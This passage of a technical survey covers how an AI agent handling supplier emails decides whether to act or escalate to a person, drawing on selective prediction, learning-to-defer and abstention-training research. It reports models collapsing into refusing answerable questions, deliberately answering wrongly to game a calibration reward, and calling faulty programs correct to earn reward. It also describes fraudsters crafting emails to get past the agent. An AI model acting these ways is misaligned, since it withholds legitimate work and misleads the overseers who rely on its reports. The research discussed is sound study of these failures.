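The owner should choose the medium cut-off. The loose one also had fewer than 2% errors, but 12 errors in 900 messages could easily come from an agent whose true error rate is above 2%. Hoeffding's formula would instead give a bound of 6.5% for the medium cut-off, and all three cut-offs would fail.

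Geifman and El-Yaniv had earlier used the exact bound in a similar method, which searches for the cut-off by repeatedly halving the range. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the network answered for almost 60% of the pictures. They could guarantee with 99.9% probability that, when it answered, the right label was missing from its top five guesses no more than 2% of the time.

Dong and Shinnou tested their method on seven open language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. They randomly split the questions into calibration and test halves, and repeated this 100 times. Qwen2.5-14B got 17% of a set of common-sense questions wrong when it answered all of them. With the exact bound and a 10% error target, it answered 87% of the questions and got 9% of those wrong. With a 5% target, it answered 66% and got 4.4% of those wrong.

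Often no acceptable cut-off could be found for strict targets. On a set of trivia questions with a 5% target, Hoeffding's bound found none in any of the 100 splits for six of the seven models. When only a few splits yield a cut-off, the error rate in those splits can exceed the target. On the common-sense questions, the exact bound gave Vicuna-13B an acceptable cut-off at the 5% target in only 14 splits, and the error rate in those averaged 5.5%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an attempt that finds no cut-off counts as a success. But an owner who keeps drawing new calibration sets until one passes no longer has the guarantee.

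The experiments also departed from the proof, which divides δ among cut-offs fixed in advance. They gave each cut-off the full δ and took the candidate cut-offs from the calibration scores. Dong and Shinnou justify using the full δ by testing the cut-offs in sequence, but a valid sequential test has to stop at the first failure, and their published algorithm continues. An owner who wants the guarantee should use the stricter version in the proof.

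When an action is rare, even a perfect record may be too short to bound the error rate. With a single cut-off, the company would need about 1,200 consecutive error-free bank-detail changes to show with 95% confidence that an agent errs on fewer than 0.25% of such changes. At 20 changes a year, that would take 60 years.

Conformal prediction offers another kind of guarantee. It compares a new case with the calibration cases and produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. An agent can act when the set contains one answer and escalate when it contains several or none. But the 95% applies to all messages, including the escalated ones, as Dong and Shinnou stress when they contrast it with their own method. If 1,000 messages arrive and the agent acts on 400, all 50 permitted errors could fall among those 400, an error rate of 12.5%.

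The same reasoning can limit the agent's miss rate on fraudulent requests. Suppose the company has records of 19 past frauds, and the agent scores each for how genuine it looks. The agent then acts only on requests that score higher than all 19. If the next fraud is like the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the chance that it ranks first and the agent acts on it is at most one in 20, or 5%.

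This looks good enough for bank details. If one request in fifty is fraudulent and the agent accepts 80% of the genuine ones, missed frauds make up only about 0.13% of the requests it acts on, within the 0.25% target. With one fraud in every fifty requests, the company would need nearly 50 years to collect 19 frauds of its own, so it would have to borrow examples from elsewhere. The larger problem is the assumption that the next fraud will resemble those examples.

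### How a hostile sender voids the guarantee

Both methods assume the calibration messages and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. In practice, the new messages must come from the same source in the same way as the old ones. The confidence bound needs this assumption to treat the 600 accepted messages as a fair sample of future ones, and the ranking argument needs it to give the next fraud an equal chance of landing in each of the 20 places.

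Fraudsters choose their wording deliberately. Suppose one learns one of the four wordings that got past the medium cut-off and sends 100 copies. The next month, the agent accepts 600 ordinary messages, four of them wrongly, and all 100 copies. It has made 104 errors in 700 decisions, or 15%, although the owner calculated an upper bound of 1.8%. The owner calculated that bound correctly, but for a different mix of messages.

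*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) shows that this defeats every selective classifier, however accurate, that decides what to accept without looking at the new messages. The ranking argument fails similarly, because a fraudster can revise an email until it looks more genuine than the 19 earlier frauds.

A stricter cut-off makes the search harder but doesn't restore the guarantee. The strict cut-off in the example had no errors in 300 messages, which is still compatible with a true error rate of 1 in 100. Weekly recalibration helps against last week's wording only if someone has discovered the fraud. Until then, the successful forgery is labelled "genuine" in the calibration set and makes the agent look more reliable than it is.

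Changes that nobody makes to exploit the agent can also break the assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of software trained on lung scans from before 2019, which might miss the abnormalities that COVID-19 causes. Similarly, an inbox changes when the company starts selling a new product. A fresh calibration set usually fixes the problem in such cases. The guarantees are therefore still useful for how well the agent does honest work, such as answering order queries, but they can't certify how well it judges who is honest.

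### Abstaining when an adversary chooses the messages

Some theorems hold even when an adversary chooses the inputs, but they rely on other assumptions. The simplest comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener. The agent starts with a list of possible rules for telling good requests from bad ones and crosses off every rule that conflicts with a labelled example. It decides a new request only if all the remaining rules agree, and otherwise abstains. As long as the true rule was on the list, the agent never makes a mistake, whoever wrote the request.

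El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other method with zero errors can have higher coverage. If the list is finite, the share of ordinary messages on which the agent abstains shrinks roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of labelled examples. If the list is infinite, the agent may have to abstain on everything, even with linear rules, which add up weighted features of a message and compare the total with a limit.

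A list of rules about an email's text is unlikely to include the true rule for which requests are safe, because a thief who has hijacked a supplier's mailbox can copy an old, genuine email.

Goldwasser and colleagues allow some errors in exchange for higher coverage. In their setting, the system first trains a classifier on n labelled examples. An adversary who knows the examples, the algorithm and the classifier then writes a batch of new cases without restriction. The system sees the whole batch, without labels, before it chooses which cases to decide.

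The Rejectron algorithm looks for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the old examples but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. It abstains wherever the two disagree, then looks for another such classifier, and stops when it can't find one. This catches an adversary who repeats a single error. A hundred copies of a misleading email are suspicious as a group, because some other classifier fits the old messages equally well and gives all hundred the opposite label.

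The guarantee depends on how flexible the rules are, as measured by their VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination. Rules with a single adjustable limit on one number have d = 1. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with n labelled examples, the error rate on the new cases and the rate of abstention on ordinary cases both stay below roughly √(d/n). If d is 10, keeping both below 1% takes roughly 100,000 examples, leaving out constants and logarithms. When new cases resemble old ones, about 1,000 are enough. The theorem sets no fixed limit on how many of the adversary's own messages the agent escalates, so an adversary who sends many strange emails could still overwhelm the bookkeeper.

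A company could meet one of the conditions by holding requests to change bank details until Friday and judging them together, which might expose a mass campaign. But a bound on the error rate still permits occasional errors, and a fraudster who targets one company may need only one. The theorem also assumes that the correct label depends only on the case itself and doesn't change. That assumption fails for the hijacked mailbox. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the result to cases where even the best rule errs at some rate η, but no method can then guarantee a combined rate of errors and needless abstentions much below √η. If the best rule gets 1% of messages wrong, that limit is on the order of 10%.

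Most agents also have to answer messages as they arrive. An adversary who picks each message in turn can make even a very simple learner keep making mistakes. Suppose the agent has to learn the invoice amount above which the owner wants to be asked. If invoices arrive at random, the agent soon learns roughly where the limit is. But if amounts can be arbitrarily precise, an adversary can always send one between the largest amount known to be fine and the smallest known to need approval, and so force mistakes forever.

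*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) lets the learner abstain in that gap. An adversary may insert any number of messages into a stream of ordinary ones, and the learner never finds out which were inserted. Any wrong answer counts as an error, but abstaining counts as one only when the message is ordinary. If ordinary amounts seldom fall in the gap, abstaining there causes few errors. If they often do, the learner should answer, because a mistake will narrow the gap considerably.

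Goel and colleagues generalise this idea and prove that the number of errors over T messages grows no faster than d² log T, however many messages the adversary inserts. For a fixed d, going from a thousand messages to a million only doubles this bound. But the learner must know in advance how ordinary messages are distributed.

Later work by Yu and Blanchard (2026), *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, shows that a learner can make errors on a shrinking share of messages without knowing the distribution. They also prove that the error bound can then no longer be logarithmic. Even for some very simple rules, an adversary can force any learner to make either T^α/32 mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 needless abstentions on average over T messages, for any α between 0 and 1. For a million messages and α = 1/2, that means an average of at least 31 mistakes or 500 needless abstentions.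 Their general guarantee assumes that the adversary plans all the inserted messages in advance. If the adversary adapts to the agent's behavior, as a fraudster would, they need further restrictions on the rules.

*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) allows for adaptive adversaries that also choose the labels, so the same email can be genuine once and fraudulent the next time. The method covers linear rules and some neural networks. In this setting, needless abstentions can grow at a rate of about T^(2/3), and so can mistakes beyond those the best single rule would have made. If hijacked mailboxes defeat every rule that looks at text, the best rule makes many mistakes too, so an agent that matches it will still make many mistakes.

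These theorems also assume feedback that a company tends not to get from its inbox. In the basic versions, the learner sees the right answer every time, and in some variants it sees it only when it answers. A company tends to learn the right answer when the agent escalates a request instead of acting on it. If the agent escalates a change to a supplier's bank details, the bookkeeper calls the supplier and finds out whether the request is real, but if the agent makes the change itself, nobody may notice a fraud until the real supplier complains about an unpaid invoice.

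Detecting manipulated messages and escalating them simplifies an agent's task less than it might seem, even though the agent doesn't have to understand those messages. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves this for classifiers whose inputs an attacker can alter by a limited amount, such as by slightly changing the pixels of a photograph. A detector is robust at distance ε if it classifies the original input correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within that distance. Tramèr shows that anyone with such a detector could build a classifier that correctly labels every version within ε/2, with no option to reject.

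A robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. Given an altered input, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and copies that label. The search always succeeds, because the original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε of the original, and a robust detector correctly labels every input it accepts in that range, so the copied label is correct. The search would take far too long in practice, but it needs no additional data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data is the main limit on robust classifiers. A claim to have built a robust detector is therefore about as surprising as a claim to have built a robust classifier. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known at the time.

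Emails have no obvious equivalent of ε, since a fraudster can rewrite the whole message. Detection is at least as hard here, because a detector that could handle any rewriting would also have to handle small changes. But the theorem covers only detectors that still accept ordinary inputs, so it doesn't rule out escalating every request of a certain kind. This is practical for bank details, which account for only 20 requests a year.

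### When one mistake is too many

Most of these guarantees limit the number or rate of mistakes, which is little use if a single mistake could ruin the company. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that must avoid any irreparable error. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step, so an agent that is safe with probability 99.9% on each message has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 messages without a catastrophe. The agent can ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current case, but it gets no other feedback and so never learns how close it came to disaster.

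Plaut and colleagues first show that, in general, an agent either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. To do better, the agent must be able to apply what it learns in one case to similar cases. They therefore assume that the mentor's action in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case, with the added risk at most proportional to the distance between the two. They also assume that the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn, either from inputs that an adversary picks exactly or from inputs random enough that the adversary can't aim at a precise point.

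Under these conditions, as the number of cases grows, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of cases where it asks for help approaches zero. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the approach to environments where the agent's actions can permanently change the situations it faces later. There too, the agent falls short of the mentor less often over time, and it asks for help less often.

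Emails with similar wording can carry different risks. Two requests to change bank details may differ by one digit of the account number, and one may send the money to a thief. The bookkeeper's approval of one request is therefore no evidence that the other is safe. The randomness condition also fails, because a fraudster chooses the exact text.

The similarity condition is more plausible if the agent compares facts about requests, such as whether the new account belongs to the supplier and whether anyone has confirmed the change by phone, instead of their wording. Plaut and colleagues allow cases to be represented in any way that gives similar cases similar risks. But the guarantee only brings the agent close to its mentor's level of safety. A bookkeeper acting as the mentor would have more information than the agent after calling the supplier, but not after only reading the same email.

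## How language models choose to escalate and how they can be trained

The simplest way to make an agent escalate is to tell it to ask a person whenever it is unsure. The model then sets its own threshold for how unsure it must be before asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who proved which threshold minimizes loss, also measured the thresholds that language models use when nobody tells them how bad a mistake would be.

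### The thresholds models already have

The experiments used eight models: a smaller and a larger one from each of the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The tasks came from records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth set of tasks, about whom a self-driving car should save, was a side check.

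Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and an accuracy signal, which was a sentence giving how often a simple statistical rule was right about such cases, and then made a prediction. One such sentence was that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. In the second turn, the model saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju plotted how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy and fitted a straight line. A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which its line crosses 50% escalation.

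The implicit thresholds ran from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its predictions even if they were certain to be right. Larger models were not consistently more cautious. The larger Qwen model's threshold was 25 percentage points higher than the smaller one's (81% against 56%), but GPT-5-mini's was 38 points lower than that of the smaller GPT-5-nano. A company that moved its supplier agent to a larger model in the same family could therefore see its escalations multiply or almost stop, even with the same instructions.

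The straight line is a rough summary, since some models' escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased. None of the thresholds was wrong in itself, because the models were given no costs on which to base a threshold, but no single threshold suits requests about both bank details and deliveries.

To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy signal and compared escalation rates. If a model escalated 30% of cases without the signal, and had also escalated 30% when the signal gave an accuracy of 85%, they took 85% as its estimate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. An owner who measured only a model's average estimate could miss large errors on particular tasks. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but was as much as 38 points too low on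 loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments.

### Telling a model what mistakes cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two models that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, so a model should act alone only when its chance of being right is above 75%. They counted how often each model made the choice this rule prescribes, with and without extra reasoning before the decision.

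| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the cost barely improved Qwen's choices unless Qwen could also reason about the cost. Reasoning without a stated cost improved Qwen's predictions but also made it escalate less, so its choices did not improve. The reasoning figures are less precise than the others because they come from 50 cases per condition instead of 250.

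Even with both, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice about one time in eight, so the researchers also fine-tuned the Qwen model, training it further on worked examples. Each example showed how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1, the cost of escalating. The fine-tuned model chose correctly in every case except a borderline one where the two costs were equal. It did as well on the film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

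Without the signal, the model's score fell to about 84%. It did the same calculation but made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% score overstates how well it can decide. At a cost ratio of 20 the threshold is 95%, so any invented figure in that range leads the model to escalate, which is often right. At a ratio of 4, where the decision depends on which figure the model invents, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

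The fine-tuned model had learned to calculate from a number it was given, and in the experiment that number was always accurate. For bank details the cost ratio is 400, so an agent that reads "99.9% of requests from this supplier are genuine" will multiply 400 by 0.1%, get 0.4, and change the account. That may be the right choice if the figure came from the company's payment records, but a figure in the email would let the sender decide whether the account is changed. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju didn't test this, but nothing in the training would teach a model to check where the number came from.

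Vague instructions can also make models abstain too often. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, gave three models obscure factual questions and told them to say "I don't know" when uncertain. This instruction cut the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered from 97% to 29%. A small Llama model answered 0.2%. Zong and colleagues then asked the models to state their confidence, added some principles about truthfulness, and announced payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. GPT-5 mini now answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong, compared with 53% when it had answered nearly everything. It was still answering too often, because those payoffs make answering worthwhile only above 70% confidence and just 64% of its answers were right.

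### Paying a model to abstain

Reinforcement learning can build the escalation threshold into the model. The model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else, including declining to answer, scores 0, the model loses nothing by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that tests of language models instead penalise errors and state the required confidence in the instructions.

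Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −λ, and abstaining 0. A model with probability q of being right expects

q − λ(1 − q)

from answering. This is above zero only when q > λ/(1 + λ). To set a threshold of p, the trainer chooses λ = p/(1 − p), so a 90% threshold needs a penalty of 9. The 99.75% threshold for bank details needs a penalty of 399. A model that knows its own chances then scores best by abstaining exactly when it should.

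A popular scoring scheme gives a model 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR* that this fixes the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of being correct, however harmful an error is. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the 1 and −1 but lets the trainer move the threshold by adjusting the reward for "I don't know". If that reward is r, answering is better only when q, the probability that the answer is correct, exceeds (1 + r)/2.

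The size of the reward for abstaining may have little effect in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained models with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which should have led them to answer only when their confidence exceeded 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards.

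Earlier researchers had met the same problem when they put the threshold in the prompt, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced it to the training method. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose the model gives six right answers and two wrong ones. The wrong ones score −1 at a 50% threshold and −9 at a 90% threshold. But GRPO divides each score's distance from the average by the spread of scores in the group, so a wrong answer counts as −1.73 and a right one as 0.58 at both thresholds, and the larger penalty has no effect. It can have an effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and those were rare.

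He and colleagues dropped the division. That exposed the opposite problem, since penalties for thresholds near 100% are enormous and can outweigh everything else, so they scaled the rewards down as training went on. Their 4-billion-parameter model responded to the accuracy requested in its prompt. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstentions rose from about 19% to 49% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points short of the 90% requested. Training included no thresholds above 90%, so these results don't show that a model could learn to meet the 99.75% that bank details require.

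In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried a gentler scale on a 14-billion-parameter model. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer earned 0.15 and a wrong one lost 0.85. They compared three changes to the training, and none brought a consistent gain. On this scale, right and wrong answers differ by exactly one point at any threshold, so a group without abstentions again carries no information about the threshold. They mention this difficulty but don't claim that it explains their results. Their training runs were also small.

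### When training teaches a model to escalate everything

Rewarding a model for abstaining can also teach it to refuse questions it is able to answer, as *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows. If the training questions are hard enough that answering all of them loses points on average, training lowers the model's general readiness to answer, so it starts refusing easy questions too. Once it almost never answers, it produces almost no good answers for training to reward.

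Trainers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, which should pull it back. Che and colleagues prove that this pull weakens along with the effect of the reward. If the model answers with probability s, both are multiplied by s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when s is 0.5 and about 0.001 when s is 0.001. Meanwhile, the average score rises from negative towards zero, so anyone watching the training curve would think the model was improving.

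Che and colleagues observed the collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On 500 questions the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. The collapse did not occur when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed as quickly and began to recover only after more than 6,000 steps. They chose the mix of questions to produce the collapse, so the experiments don't show how common it is.

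The same condition could easily arise for a supplier agent. If 98% of requests to change bank details are genuine and the penalty for acting on a false one is 399, acting on all of them scores 0.98 − 399 × 0.02, or about −7 per request. Escalating them all might be right. But if the company trained one model on both these requests and order queries, the model could stop answering the order queries too.

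*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies when rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" on school mathematics problems makes it collapse into abstaining. The model was initially right on 70% of the problems it answered, so it should keep answering as long as 70% of the reward for a right answer exceeds the reward for abstaining. No run that met this condition ended in collapse, defined as answering a fifth of the problems or fewer. A run that narrowly misses the condition can still avoid collapse if the model's accuracy improves fast enough that answering earns more than abstaining before the model stops trying.

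The same paper covers a case closer to handling incoming requests. Two models had to judge whether computer programs were correct. They could prove a program faulty by giving an input on which it failed, but they received a reward for answering "correct" without any check on that answer. When that reward was high enough, the models learned to call faulty programs correct. A company that rewards its agent for every request closed without a complaint would create a similar incentive, because unnoticed fraud also brings no complaint.

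### Training the confidence and keeping the threshold outside

Che and colleagues' remedy is to remove abstention from training. The model has to answer every question and report a confidence c. It earns a reward for being right, plus a second score of 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. On average, the second score is highest when c equals the true chance of being right. The owner applies the threshold only when the model is in use. With this training, the small model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The confidence in these experiments came from a probe, so the results don't show that a model would learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

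If the penalty for miscalibration counts more than the reward for being right, a model can score better by giving a wrong answer on purpose. Suppose the penalty counts double, so that with a reported confidence of c, a right answer scores 1 − 2(1 − c)² and a wrong one scores −2c². A model with a 30% chance of being right that honestly reports 30% scores −0.12 on average, but it scores 0 if it deliberately answers wrongly and reports 0%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found models doing this. On hard questions from a set with some source documents missing, accuracy was 21% after ordinary training and under 10% with the double penalty. Some replies were just "Unknown", with a confidence of zero. Tan and colleagues prove that the incentive to fail disappears if the penalty counts no more than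 the reward for being right.

A company can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to decide which answers to release. This was the part of Terven and colleagues' study that worked. On a set of trivia questions, the trained selector raised coverage from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among released answers from 23% to 14.5%, compared with using the answering model's own confidence (adjusted to match past results). Training all three selectors took under two hours, while the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took nearly 24. On questions from a different source, however, 43% of the released answers were wrong, and a system that never answered would have scored higher.

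Zhang and colleagues found that abstention training with the 1, 0, −1 reward improved models overall by teaching them to answer more questions correctly. Of the answers the trained models withheld, 84% would have been wrong, about the same share as when semantic entropy was used to decide which answers the untrained models should withhold. When the researchers instead trained a model purely for accuracy and used a probe to decide what to withhold, its error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than that of the abstention-trained models at the same coverage.

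These experiments used small open models and short factual questions, but they favour keeping the escalation threshold outside the model, which also suits triage. The company can then set a threshold for each action and change it as soon as its costs change. If the threshold were trained into the model, the company would have to retrain the model with new rewards, which might have no effect.

### Whether agents know when to ask

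Sometimes an agent is sure of its answer because it hasn't noticed that the request leaves something out. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in database queries. Annotators planted three to five gaps in each task by removing a needed fact, making a request ambiguous or adding a contradiction. Most of the gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. A database request might be for "quick pit stops", for example, with no definition of "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, and the colleague supplied the missing fact if the question addressed the gap.

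When Claude Opus 4.6 had all the information it needed, it solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to ask for missing information, it solved 39%. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5%. On the software tasks, every model solved less than 10% when it had to ask. These pass rates make the agents seem less likely to ask than they were, because missing a single gap was enough to fail a task. Even so, GPT-5.3-Codex found only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the four models there, found 61%. Newer models may do better.

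Trinh and colleagues also scored the agents' questions with a measure called Ask-F1. It combines the share of gaps the agent found with the share of its questions that were relevant, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. An agent that asked 50 questions to find four of five gaps would score 14.5%. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 22.3%. The GPT models seldom detected missing information, while Claude often recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

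Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a deduction of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. Ignoring the final reward, a question was worth asking if it had more than a one-in-four chance of being relevant. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks. The tests were small, with 30 tasks in each field.

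*Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a model for explaining what is missing. When a question can't be answered, the model gets 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if it correctly identifies the problem. An agent trained this way might tell the bookkeeper that nobody has confirmed the new account by phone, which is more useful than just saying "unsure". But when a question can be answered, the model gets −1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, so if it knows the question has an answer, it should always guess. For an agent that can change payment records, a wrong answer would have to get the −1 and "I don't know" the 0.

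In HiL-Bench, the simulated colleague had the right answer and no reason to lie. An agent that has learned to ask whoever seems to have the missing information may reply to the label supplier's email to check the new account number. If a thief controls the supplier's mailbox, the thief will confirm the number.

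## Handing a message to a person who is busy and fallible

The simplest version of the cost rule assumes the bookkeeper answers every question correctly for $5. A real bookkeeper approves some frauds and rejects some honest requests, and may do both more often as the queue grows. Escalating a message therefore doesn't make it safe. How much it helps depends on who receives it and how many other messages that person has already read that day.

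### Who would do better on this message

Learning to defer means training a system to send each case to whichever of the model or the human is likelier to get it right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the loss that such a system should minimise. As in selective prediction, let f(x) be the model's answer to message x, and let g(x) be 1 if the system uses that answer and 0 if it escalates. If m is the reviewer's answer and y the correct one, then

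system loss = average of [loss(f(x), y) × g(x) + loss(m, y) × (1 − g(x))]

The first term counts the agent's errors on the messages it decides, and the second counts the reviewer's errors on the messages it escalates. Selective risk leaves out the second term. An agent can therefore lower its selective risk by passing hard messages to a person who will get them wrong.

If all errors cost the same, the system loss is lowest when the agent decides a message only if its chance of being right is higher than the reviewer's. Suppose three messages arrive, with these chances of a correct decision:

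| Message | Agent | Bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| New bank details, which the bookkeeper checks by phone | 98% | 99.9% |
| Disputed delivery with two credit notes | 80% | 95% |
| Technical question about label glue, in Portuguese | 70% | 40% |

Comparing the two columns leads the agent to escalate the bank details and keep the Portuguese question, which the bookkeeper can't read. If it escalated whatever it was least sure about, it would send the Portuguese question first and keep the bank details. The agent only needs to know how often the bookkeeper is right about such requests, not what the supplier will say on the phone. When some errors do more harm than others, the system compares expected harm instead of chances, and it can add a penalty for taking up the reviewer's time.

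The system loss is hard to train on directly. An answer is either right or wrong, so a small change to the model usually leaves the count of errors where it was and gives the training nothing to follow. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth loss by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. For each message, the model divides a total of 1 among the ordinary answers and "defer". If q(y) is the share it gives to the correct answer and q(defer) the share it gives to deferring, the loss on one training example is

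−log q(y) − [m = y] × log q(defer)

The bracket is 1 if the reviewer got this example right and 0 otherwise. The model can lower its loss by learning the answer itself, but deferring lowers the loss only if the reviewer was right.

Suppose that for a certain kind of message "grant" is correct 70% of the time and "refuse" 30%, and that the reviewer is right 90% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the shares for "grant", "refuse" and "defer" are in the proportions 70 to 30 to 90, or 37%, 16% and 47%. "Defer" has the largest share, so the agent escalates. If the reviewer were right only 60% of the time, the shares would be 44%, 19% and 38%, and the agent would grant the request. Mozannar and Sontag prove in general that minimising the smooth loss leads to the same decisions as minimising the system loss, provided the model is flexible enough and has enough data.

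A developer could instead train one model to answer and another to predict the reviewer's errors, then compare their confidence. With unlimited data this also gives the best rule, but the answering model needlessly learns to answer cases the reviewer will handle anyway. Mozannar and Sontag compared the two approaches on photographs in ten categories, with a simulated reviewer who knew five of them and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training pictures, joint training got 70% right and separate training 62%. The gap was smaller with a simulated reviewer based on real people's labels (96.3% against 95.1%), and the two methods did about equally well on offensive tweets.

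In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out a practical drawback of joint training. The model ends up weakest on the cases it would normally pass on, so it does badly if the reviewer is away and it has to decide them. They also cite work by Verma and Nalisnick showing that Mozannar and Sontag's loss gives miscalibrated estimates of the reviewer's reliability. A company with one bookkeeper has reason to prefer separate models, since the bookkeeper takes holidays and the cost rule needs accurate estimates of both the model's and the bookkeeper's reliability.

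Reviewers also come and go, and their reliability changes over time. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) study this setting in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*. Their system finds out only whether the option it chose was right, so it sometimes has to pick a seldom-used option at random to learn about it. That is harmless for questions about carton sizes, but no company would want its agent to accept new bank details at random. Under some technical assumptions, the system's extra losses over T messages, compared with the best fixed rule of a simple kind, grow no faster than T^(2/3), so the average extra loss per message shrinks towards zero. The result also assumes that the sequence of messages is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a fraudster who reacts to what the agent does.

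### Sharing out a reviewer's time

These comparisons treat each message separately, so a bookkeeper who was better than the agent at everything would receive every message. DeCCaF, a method by Alves and colleagues, adds workload limits. One model estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent, and a second estimates how likely each reviewer is to judge it correctly. The second model can learn from ordinary records, in which only one reviewer saw each case. A program then assigns a batch of cases together, minimising the expected cost of errors while keeping each reviewer within a set number of cases. The company can change these limits for every batch without retraining the models.

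Suppose the supplier agent has three doubtful requests and the bookkeeper has time for two checks. The agent thinks a change of bank details is 98% likely to be genuine, a refund 90% and a changed delivery date 80%. Acting on them unchecked would cost an average of $40, $30 and $4. The bookkeeper should check the bank details and the refund, although the agent is least sure about the delivery date. If 60 messages need checking and the bookkeeper can manage 20, the agent can use the same method to pick the 20 checks that prevent the largest losses.

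Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on applications to open bank accounts, using teams of nine simulated fraud analysts and synthetic records modelled on real ones. Across six combinations of error costs and alert rates, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. In one of the six, it did no better than assigning cases at random.

Messages in a batch wait until the batch is complete, and escalated messages also wait behind one another. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) models a platform whose human moderators fall behind. Standard learning to defer applies a fixed penalty per case and assumes an immediate answer, but this model adds a loss for delay that grows with congestion. If the bookkeeper clears 20 messages a day and 60 are already waiting, the next one waits three days, and E should include the loss from that delay.

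### How often people catch a bad request

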